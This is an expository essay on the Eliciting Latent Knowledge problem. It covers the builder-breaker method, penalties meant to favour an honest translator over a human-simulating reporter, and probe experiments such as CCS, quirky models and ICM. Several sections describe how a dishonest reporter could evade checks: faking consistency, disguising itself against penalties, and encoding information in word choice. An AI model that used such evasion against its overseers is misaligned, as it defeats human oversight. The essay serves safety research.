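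Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked when a failure story is compelling enough to send Christiano back to look for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases for iterated amplification early on, including translating between two languages with the help of people who each know only one of them, and reproducing brilliant flashes of insight. Christiano's later objection to iterated amplification seemed to Shah a clearer and more general statement of the same worry, so he asked what had changed.

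Christiano answered that iterated amplification had probably always had failure stories. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, and there is no clear line between a big change and a new algorithm. His low bar for failure stories therefore determines whether a proposal has failed, but not whether to repair or abandon it.

Shah also offered a story that seems to defeat every algorithm, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model has learnt a rule that fails in that circumstance, and disaster follows. Christiano said he starts from stories like this but asks what the rule is and why it would lead the model to kill anyone. He agreed that deciding when to stop asking takes discretion. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet. In a later review of the post, Ben Pace likewise described the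 standards for a plausible story and a sufficiently precise algorithm as judgment calls.

These exchanges leave the boundary of *P* unclear. Researchers may discard a good strategy if a judge admits a story that could never happen, and a developer may later trust a bad strategy if a judge excludes a story that could happen. Christiano's default of admitting stories makes the second, more dangerous mistake less likely, but it doesn't help with stories that nobody proposes.

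### Does a correct translation exist?

The problem statement also shapes *P* before any failure story is told, by assuming there is a right way to translate the predictor's model of the world into human concepts. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues write that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's both predict well because both correspond to reality. The direct translator would map the predictor's model to reality, and then reality to the human's model.

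That leaves open what to do when a human concept doesn't correspond to anything in particular. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Something real produces the pattern these people call miasma, so if ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, unless someone poisoned them. But Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the concept is not rich enough to make any answer unambiguous.

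Two models can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a difficulty philosophers know from W. V. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation between such models is still guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable *A*, and Bob with a latent variable *B*. A latent variable is a quantity that the agent infers but does not observe. The theorem concerns two conditions.

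- **Mediation:** once an agent's latent variable is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. For Alice, this means *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *A*) *P*(*X*₂ | *A*).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out Alice's variable, so *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

When Alice's variable *A* and Bob's variable *B* both satisfy mediation, Alice can be sure that *A* is a function of *B*, whatever *B* Bob chose, if and only if *A* also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call such an *A* a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can work out the temperature from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

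Under redundancy, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain everything about *A*. Under mediation, whatever they share must pass through *B*, so *B* determines *A*. Conversely, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must cover that choice, so *X*₁ alone must determine *A*, and the same goes for *X*₂.

If Alice is the vault's owner and Bob is the predictor, the theorem shows that some human concepts have a counterpart in any predictor that meets the conditions, however alien it is. But Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. Two observables have an exact natural latent only if each observable alone determines some shared quantity exactly, and the two are independent given that quantity.

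Redundancy fails for the diamond if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two stretches of camera footage, because neither reveals whether the diamond is there after undetectable tampering. The theorem also has an approximate form, but it tolerates a little uncertainty on average, and rare thefts add very little to that average. If footage showing a safe diamond is misleading once in a thousand cases, it leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. A latent variable could miss every one of those thefts and stay within a tolerance of that size. The owner would need other observables, such as light reaching different parts of the room, on which the human and the predictor agree and which the thief cannot falsify.

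Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than the theorem, claiming that many kinds of mind in the same environment will in fact converge on roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain concepts humans recognise, and that researchers can graft parts of one network onto another. The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks, because current systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made, and their agreement may come from this shared training data. A strategy that needed the hypothesis to hold for future predictors would make an empirical bet.

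ARC's game does not need to assume that a correct translation always exists. The breaker wins only if the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and without a correct translation there is no clear answer to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues plan to handle clear cases first and then look for cases where nobody can say what the reporter should do. For now, the game covers only cases where a translation exists.

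A critic can object that this limit may exclude the most dangerous predictors, and that a developer could not tell whether theirs was among them. The best reply is that safety questions can avoid the concepts that translate badly. Suppose an AI thinks in terms of constantly changing fields, and someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, piece by piece. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish a chair that looks the same because it was left alone from one that looks the same because it was replaced, which requires much less agreement about concepts than deciding whether it is the same chair. A developer who assumes that every danger will show up in a question of this sort is still betting.

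### Recognising knowledge without defining it

The game also requires judges to recognise when a model knows better than its answer suggests. Christiano and colleagues list seven signs. Suppose that a model gives answer *A* to a question about some fact *Z*, when the better answer is *A*′. The case that it knew better is strong if:

1. The question is plainly about *Z*, both here and in all the relevant training examples.
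2. *A* and *A*′ are very different answers.
3. *Z* has observable effects, which humans roughly understand.
4. The AI understands how humans use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where humans could judge *Z* for themselves, if that reduced its loss.
5. *Z* matters to the task, so the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the AI achieves a lower loss because it does.
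7. In the case at hand, that feature gives the AI a much lower loss than it would have if *A* were the better answer.

None of these signs is necessary for knowledge, and a breaker might describe a model that shows all seven but intuitively does not know. The builder would then have to argue that the model lacks the knowledge. The list limits the method's scope to failures that will be convincing, and is not a prediction about trained models.

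But the limit excludes some facts an owner would care about. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. The footage will look the same either way, so predicting it doesn't require working out what the thief decides. The predictor might represent the tampering but not the theft, and a reporter that failed to mention the theft would not count as dishonest. The owner would have to ask instead whether the camera still shows the room.

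A more serious objection concerns signs six and seven. A judge can check them in a test case because the breaker invented the predictor and can say what each variable means. Nobody may be able to say this for a trained network, and Christiano and colleagues admit they do not know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary situation. A defender of their approach can reply that the judges need the criteria only to reject strategies on paper. If a strategy works on every model in *P*, its user never has to decide what a particular network knows. This reply holds only if the disputed cases are harmless, which the criteria cannot establish.

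### A solution must be cheap

ARC's requirement that honesty take few more resources than the unaligned benchmark also determines which failure stories count. The breaker defeated AI-assisted science by suggesting that humans might need more compute than gradient descent to learn the same facts. This counts as a failure only because ARC limits the builder's resources. Without that limit, the builder could let the humans keep learning.

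Ideally, Christiano and colleagues want the extra resources a method needs to grow more slowly than the resources the benchmark needs. If the extra started at 10 percent of the benchmark's resources and grew with their square root, its share would fall to 1 percent for a benchmark that needs a hundred times as much. No method has yet met this standard in the worst case.

ARC's economic reason for the ceiling is an empirical claim, but a pessimistic one. If that claim were false, a cheap, honest method would work just as well. The ceiling is therefore a requirement that ARC sets for itself to limit scope. It would become part of a bet if someone concluded that developers will adopt any safe method that is cheap enough.

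Christiano and colleagues still see a use for strategies that fail in the worst case. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little warning, they would train many different reporters, using several of those strategies, and treat an action as problematic if any reporter reported tampering. A critic might still say that ARC is throwing away useful methods, because developers may be able to train incomprehensible models only for narrow jobs and leave the overall picture to humans, or governments may tolerate a safe system that costs twice as much. Christiano and colleagues set aside the hope of narrow models because they want to remove the incentive to take risks even if broad, incomprehensible models prove extremely useful.

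The benchmark also limits which failure stories the method admits. ARC asks for an honest counterpart to a model trained by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues expect that people or AIs will eventually find better ways to build AI, some very different from machine learning, but they leave the alignment of those systems to future humans and AIs.

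## Whether direct translation is simpler or faster than simulating a human

A regularizer adds a penalty to the reporter's training loss. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

error on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number the developers choose to set how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator make equally few errors, so training favours whichever has the lower penalty. A builder who wants the direct translator has to find some property, such as length or running time, on which it always does better.

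Christiano and colleagues present the idea that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator as an intuition that a builder might have, then reject it with a counterexample. They test four other penalties the same way, but they are less sure of some of those counterexamples.

### Counting the bits

Intuitively, a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans think, including every concept and the relations between them, while a direct translator only has to specify how to find each concept in the predictor. The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs only a few definitions, but the simulator still needs the entire human model, because what a person believes about the diamond may depend on anything else they believe.

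The breaker replies that the simulator's length depends only on the human's Bayes net, while the translator's also depends on the predictor's. Suppose the simulator takes *S* bits to write down, and the translator takes *T*(*N*) bits when the predictor has *N* variables. *S* stays the same as *N* grows, so if *T*(*N*) grows without limit, it eventually exceeds *S*, and a penalty on length then favours the simulator.

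Some invented numbers show where the order reverses. Suppose the human net has 1,000 concepts and each takes 2,000 bits to describe, including its relations to the others. The inference procedure and the code that extracts the video take another 500,000 bits, so

*S* = 1,000 × 2,000 + 500,000 = 2.5 million bits.

Suppose also that each human concept depends on one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, and that the translator spends 10 bits on each variable it uses. Then

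*T*(*N*) = 1,000 × 10 × *N*/1,000 = 10*N* bits,

and the two lengths are equal at *N* = 250,000. A translator for a single question that involves three concepts needs only 0.03*N* bits.

| Variables in the predictor | Human simulator (bits) | Full translator (bits) | Translator for one question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 million | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 250,000 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 7,500 |
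| 1 million | 2.5 million | 10 million | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 2.5 million | 1 billion | 3 million |

Asking only one question raises the crossover from 250,000 variables to about 83 million but doesn't remove it. The crossover would disappear if the translator could define a diamond in a fixed number of bits, no matter how large the predictor became.

Christiano and colleagues use an example to explain why the definitions might keep getting longer. A predictor models low-level physics, and a reporter has to translate that model into the number of people in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, longer with molecules, longer again with atoms, and longest with fields. They admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that nobody could add layers forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But other mismatches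 between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and existing neural networks already look complex enough for translation to be long.

Beyond the crossover, the penalty does harm because it biases training towards the simulator. Without the penalty, nobody knows which reporter training will find. The developer would see the same perfect score on the training questions with either reporter.

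The crossover may also come at fewer variables than estimated above. A good predictor of footage that contains people probably has its own model of people, which the reporter could reuse. If reusing it took 50,000 bits, the simulator would become shorter than the full translator at 5,000 variables. Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave this possibility out of their main argument. Even if a builder prevented the reuse, a reporter could model humans from scratch and still be shorter than the translator.

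### A world small enough to write down

Because the SmartVault is too complicated to describe exactly, Christiano and colleagues repeat the argument in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The predictor in this example has a correct model of the rules. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and infer objects from how these counts change. They know of an object of size 4 that stays still and one of size 5 that moves diagonally, and they call anything too confusing to classify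 "active" or "stable".

Suppose someone asks how likely the diagonal mover is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up this object, then adds the probabilities of the histories in which the pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator works out the counts humans would see in each history, then computes what they would infer from those counts.

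The translator has to store the pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The human account of how objects behave grows more slowly. For example, the diagonal mover fits in a 3 by 3 square, which takes 9 bits to store at one bit per cell. An object that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square may need up to a million bits, but the description "moves diagonally at speed 1" is the same length for an object of any size.

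The translator could also take longer to run because it checks every cell of the pattern, whereas the simulator works with counts, which Christiano and colleagues assume get coarser as the objects get larger. They conclude only that the simulator could be both shorter and faster, which is enough for a worst-case argument.

A builder could object that the translator only needs to store a few facts that identify the pattern, and a search could then find it. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which the reporter would specify that a diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the earth's mantle, and training would look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits. If these facts pick out diamonds uniquely, the translator doesn't need to store everything else humans know about diamonds, and that knowledge can be used to check the result. The translator could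 then be shorter than a simulator, which has to store it all.

A simulator's answers about diamonds would fit the same facts, so the builder needs a short description of a family of functions that includes the translator and excludes the simulator. It is unclear whether such a description exists.

### Reusing the predictor's work

A penalty on running time relies on a different intuition, that the simulator has to work through the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. The earlier counterexample at first seems to apply here too. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a translator that performs a quick operation on many of them becomes slow, while the time needed to simulate a human seems to stay fixed.

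But the computation needed to simulate a human may not stay fixed. The simulator that the builder's improved data doesn't rule out does the best inference it can, and working back from what the camera shows to what might have caused it can be very hard. The predictor has already done comparable work to predict the video. The direct translator can reuse the result, while the simulator starts again from the footage. Direct translation may therefore save more computation as predictors become larger and solve harder problems.

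Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vault's camera has 100 weaknesses and that the simulator takes 1,000 steps to check for one. If a human operator exploits a single weakness, the simulator can find it in 100,000 steps. If the operator uses three in sequence, the simulator has about a million sequences to check, which takes a billion steps. If the translator needs 10 million steps to read the predictor's conclusion, it is 100 times slower than the simulator when the operator uses one weakness but 100 times faster when the operator uses three.

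The breaker answers that training may contain only easy problems. Some inference problems, such as decrypting a message, are far too hard for any reporter, but the predictor may fail on these too, and then the translator gets no more answers right than the simulator. The builder needs problems that are hard to solve from the footage but that the predictor has solved, and humans must know the answers. An operator who plans the tricks might supply some of these problems. Translation must also be the most efficient way to save time, since a modified simulator might find a better shortcut.

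Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones. They cannot rule out that a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the question to further research.

### Reading the predictor before it finishes

The predictor computes the final video last. A simulator needs that video to work out what a human would conclude from it, but a translator can stop once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen rips on camera long after the thief has gone. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

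The builder can therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, repeat the whole prediction itself and incur almost no penalty.

To break this strategy, the breaker reuses the example of the thief who first tampers perfectly with the camera and later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is complete, humans will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A bad reporter can stop computing as soon as it finds a good argument that *either* the diamond will stay *or* humans will believe that it stays, and then answer that the diamond is safe.

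With a large predictor, looking for such shortcuts is worthwhile even if they rarely work. If a search takes 1 unit of computation, finishing the prediction takes 1,000, and one search in 100 succeeds, then each unit used for searching saves 10 on average. Christiano and colleagues treat the strategy as broken, on the sole condition that the shortcut helps at least once on the training set.

The bad reporter still has to do something like translation whenever it finds no shortcut. If developers knew which shortcuts a reporter used, they might recover the translator by training the reporter to do well with those shortcuts and then removing them. In general they won't know, so Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization, with AI-assisted humans in place of the reporter. Developers would search for information that helps these humans score well under the penalty, such as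 a method of translation and a set of shortcuts. They would then ask the same humans for honest answers, which need only the translation.

This would work only if the penalties forced a typical bad reporter to use translation somewhere. Christiano and colleagues think better penalties could plausibly do this, but put the chance below 50 percent.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might test whether a diamond is present by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give meaningless answers for a predictor whose variables mean something else. A human simulator needs only the variables that represent the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can use this difference by penalising reporters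 that work with many predictors.

Nobody can count all possible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues propose an indirect measure. They search for the simplest alternative predictor for which the reporter still gives plausible answers. If this alternative is much simpler than the real predictor, the reporter depended on little of the real predictor's structure and receives a large penalty.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives a deeper justification. If we know what the human model looks like, a translator tells us a lot about the predictor, so the bits that specify the translator could also help specify the predictor. For example, suppose the translator takes 5 million bits, the simulator 2.5 million and the predictor 10 million. If the translator makes 3 million of the predictor's bits unnecessary, it adds only 2 million bits to the total, while a simulator that saves nothing adds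 2.5 million.

The breaker describes a simulator that has memorised the real predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check and gives a nonsensical answer if the predictor differs from the memorised one. It passes the test because it works with exactly one predictor, and the spot checks take little time. Its only added disadvantage is the length of the memorised description.

Memorising the predictor takes few extra bits if the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics may contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws, just as the Game of Life has three rules and any number of cells. Suppose that such a predictor takes only 1 million bits in the example above. The translator can then save at most 1 million bits, so it still adds at least 4 million to the total. The memorising simulator adds only 2.5 million, because the extra million bits it contains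 replace the separate description of the predictor.

The builder can answer that no realistic predictor is so simple. Even if the laws of physics are short, the predictor must also know which starting arrangements of atoms are likely, and these include people and their psychology. Christiano and colleagues reply that a simulator describes the human part of the world just as well as a translator does, so that part gives neither an advantage. They don't think the strategy can solve the problem, but acknowledge that the question "isn't completely settled". They think the strategy is more promising in what they call the apparently typical case, where the reporter is much less complex than the predictor.

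### Comparing answers across cases

So far the reporter has answered each question separately. A builder could instead compare its answers across many inputs. If two episodes have nearly identical actions and footage, but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where the tampering is visible, humans have reason to suspect that the reporter is simulating a human.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler sign, a feature *X* of the vault's actions that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeated access to one location in memory. When *X* is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 percent to tampering and 1 percent to a successful defence of the diamond. The human, who doesn't understand *X*, assigns 1 percent to each. The probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50 percent according to the predictor and about 2 percent according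 to the human.

The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, and treats tampering and a successful defence as independent. The simulator starts with the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, and explains it with the human's net. It assigns about 25 percent to each explanation because the human considers them equally likely. It reports both less than 1 percent of the time, since one is enough to explain the footage, whereas if the two were independent they would occur together about 6 percent of the time. A penalty on this strange negative correlation would favour the translator.

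Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, gives some reason for hope. If a weak examiner questions one powerful witness, the witness can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two witnesses who cannot communicate must agree in advance on a story that covers everything either of them might be asked, which in general they cannot do even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much broader class of problems with two witnesses than with one. Similarly, if a reporter has no information about which other cases humans will compare, the truth may be easier for it to compute than a consistent lie.

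But the breaker can describe a reporter that fakes consistency. It starts with the simulator's answers, looks for suspicious correlations and adjusts the answers to remove them. The direction of the adjustment depends on whether humans overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond looks safe. Running the predictor on many inputs would reveal this, but would take a great deal of computation if the predictor is large.

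A reporter might get the same information with less computation from a medium-sized, intermediate model. If the human's net has size *n*, the intermediate model 2*n* and the predictor 10¹²*n*, the reporter can consult the intermediate model many times and still do less work than a direct translator. Such a reporter could appear more consistent than an honest one, because the human's net contains errors that an honest reporter would not hide.

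Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They are most excited about the vaguer idea of asking *why* the answers are consistent. For example, a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, that connection is a short explanation of why the translator's answers agree. A simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that humans will find coherent. Researchers could use a penalty to favour the translator's kind of explanation if they could define "explanation" precisely.

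### When the labels are wrong

All these comparisons assume perfect labels, but confident mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. Let *e* be the extra average error that the translator incurs because of them. Training still favours it only if

*e* < λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty).

Suppose λ is 0.1, the simulator's penalty is higher by 0.01, and each wrong label gives the translator an error of 1. Training will then select the translator only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. If the translator has the higher penalty, training won't select it, however careful the labelling is.

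This is why Christiano and colleagues look for a suitable penalty before they worry about labels. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed a similar problem earlier, was more concerned about the labels. In their account, he expected that a sufficiently powerful AI would best predict human labels by modeling the human who gave them.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the error rate low enough. Training could count an answer as wrong only when a human is confident that some alternative is better, which avoids penalising the translator for harmless differences in wording. An AI critic could point out how a human might be mistaken, so that people label only cases they are sure about. Developers could look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases, and check or discard them.

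Learning from fewer examples would help too. A set of 10,000 examples will probably contain no mistakes if the error rate is well below one in 10,000, while a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion. But some methods that speed up learning let the reporter share the predictor's parameters, which can make it easier to simulate a human.

A developer could estimate the error rate by planting tricks and counting how many the labellers miss. But the developer can only plant tricks that people can invent, so assuming the same rate for tampering that nobody understands would be an empirical bet.

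### Later proposals and the same gap

Researchers then tried to separate the two reporters in other ways. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano restates proposals from Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Davidad, and gives one or two counterexamples that he thinks would break each one. He traces the proposals to two hopes. One is that if an AI tampers with one sensor, humans could discover that something was wrong by deploying another sensor or running an experiment, perhaps designed with an AI's help. The other is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering, for example because both exploit the same unknown physics.

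Relying on more sensors and experiments is the same empirical bet as relying on extra cameras. Hoping that an AI's hidden methods will resemble the clumsy ones is also a bet, and it fails if the AI finds a hidden method that has nothing in common with them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the entries to its 2022 contest, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. An ordinary simulator would miss the reward because its answers depend only on the footage. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a human would consider possible, so its answers vary but remain uninformative.

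Another proposal was to penalise reporters that contain a usable model of human behaviour. A simulator can avoid this penalty if its program is too scrambled to adapt easily for predicting anything else about humans. Scrambling makes the program longer and slower, as does random choice, but beyond the crossover the simulator has room for these additions. In the invented example, when the predictor has a million variables, the simulator is 7.5 million bits shorter than the translator, and the breaker can use some of those bits for whatever disguise the new penalty requires.

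Some of the proposals need a different answer, including one that would penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, however, training must measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the change in the predictor's state. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, a small change to its state, such as inserting the word "not", can represent a large change in the world. Honest answers would then change abruptly too, so the translator would also be penalised.

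Another group of contest entries proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could encode information in its choice of words, so contestants restricted the possible answers and checked them for consistency. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about details the footage doesn't settle, including whether tampering has occurred. The Alignment Research Center concedes that doing this efficiently requires a further, substantive pessimistic assumption about the world.

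It makes a similar concession about compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter can answer questions but cannot reconstruct the video. The ideal compression would simulate human beliefs and discard everything that humans find meaningless, which would also give a dishonest reporter what it needs. It is unclear whether a reasonable amount of computation would be enough to do this, and the proposal does seem to make dishonest reporting harder.

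### The bets that the game exposed

Each of the five penalties would have required a developer to assume something about the predictor or the training data.

| What training penalises | What the developer would bet on | A case that breaks it | How firm is the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The translator stays shorter than the simulator | A very large predictor whose concepts are far from human ones | Christiano and colleagues expect it to defeat essentially every version |
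| Running time | Training contains problems that are easiest to answer by translation | All the training problems are easy to solve from the footage | Open |
| Reading late variables | No shortcut reveals what humans will believe before the truth is settled | Perfect tampering that precedes the theft | Firm, if the shortcut ever helps in training |
| Working with many predictors | The predictor is complex enough for the translator to help describe it | Few laws that govern many atoms | Probably broken, but not settled |
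| Inconsistent answers | Faking consistency takes more work than translation | A medium-sized model that reveals human errors cheaply | Far from certain |

Assuming that direct translation is simpler or faster than simulating a human would have been a dangerous empirical bet, because a developer who lost it would still see perfect scores in training. The breaker exposed the bet by asking what happens when the predictor grows or the training problems are easy. "Translation seems simpler" then became *T*(*N*) < *S*, which could be false for a given predictor.

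The game doesn't show which side of the crossover a real predictor is on. A developer could estimate *S* by training a human simulator on labels from people who had been fooled. To measure *T*(*N*) the same way, they would need to train a direct translator, and if they could do that reliably, they would already have solved the problem. Experiments can get around this only where someone other than the labellers knows the truth.

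## What experiments on trained models show about honest reporting

Researchers can create cases where a model has information its labellers lack by keeping the answers from the labellers, or by training the model to hide something. They then question a reporter and count its mistakes. If the reporter repeats its labellers' mistakes even though the model had the correct information, the strategy that produced the reporter has a real counterexample, and nobody has to argue that the case is plausible. If the reporter answers honestly, the strategy has worked in that case, but the breaker can still describe another where it fails.

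More good results don't remove this asymmetry. A reporter that answers 300 test questions without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1 percent, because a reporter with a higher rate would do so less than 5 percent of the time. But this holds only for questions like those in the test, and the test cannot include tampering that no human understands. A developer who is making an empirical bet can still count good results as evidence.

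Bad results need care too, because an experimenter has to establish that the model knew better.

### Early probes

The early experiments used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) and scores whether a statement is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without labels, which leaves no labelling mistakes to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one "No". It subtracts each group's average activation, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

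[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that outputs a probability of one half for everything.

Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on ten datasets. Across all models except one that had already trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce further errors. When the models were asked directly, this did not mislead most of them, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS on the same model was still 83.8 percent accurate. These averages do not separate easy questions from hard ones.

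Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect CCS score without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, coded as 1 or 0, a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both parts of the formula zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the prompts for film reviews, the probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many detected the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

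In a subtler version, Alice's earlier answers showed that she always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then gave Alice's answer about companies, though other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one. Even without a planted distraction, an ordinary prompt gave poor accuracy on TruthfulQA, a harder set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal readings.

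A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the answer and the unsupervised probes missed it. The result is therefore a counterexample to CCS. But the unsupervised probes may not have found anyone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the version with Alice's stated opinion, the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

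Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, directly tested the effect of question difficulty. They fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, in addition problems with Bob in the prompt, they accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. The main test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of the Bob questions.

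Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the hard questions, a probe that had learnt Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, which recovers 75 percent of the gap between those two scores, compared with 89 percent when the questions did not get harder. On one set of science questions it recovered only 40 percent. Probes on later layers, nearer the output, sometimes matched Bob's answers. CCS recovered 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use hard questions without labels.

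A linear probe is a very short program, so these results show that some translators are short in models of this size, but not whether translators stay short as models grow.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results without labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learnt only to predict text, to find labels that fit together. For a set *D* of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it tries to maximise

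*U*(*D*) = α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem, both marked correct. Counting contradictions stops the method from giving every example the same label. The search has four steps:

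1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

| Task | ICM | Fine-tuning on reference labels | CCS |
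|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgment per example) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The blog task matters most for ELK because the model is much better at it than people are. Five annotators averaged 60 percent, and the researchers knew the answers only because the bloggers had stated their gender. ICM elicited nearly all of the model's ability, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not. The annotators were right on only 53.8 percent of the 48 examples they labelled for the prompt, which is close to chance, so the prompted model may have scored lower because it learned nothing from the labels rather than because it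 imitated human error.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours mentioning the sun. The method finds only concepts that are already salient to the model, and Wen and colleagues say that humans still have to check whether the model's concept matches the intended one.

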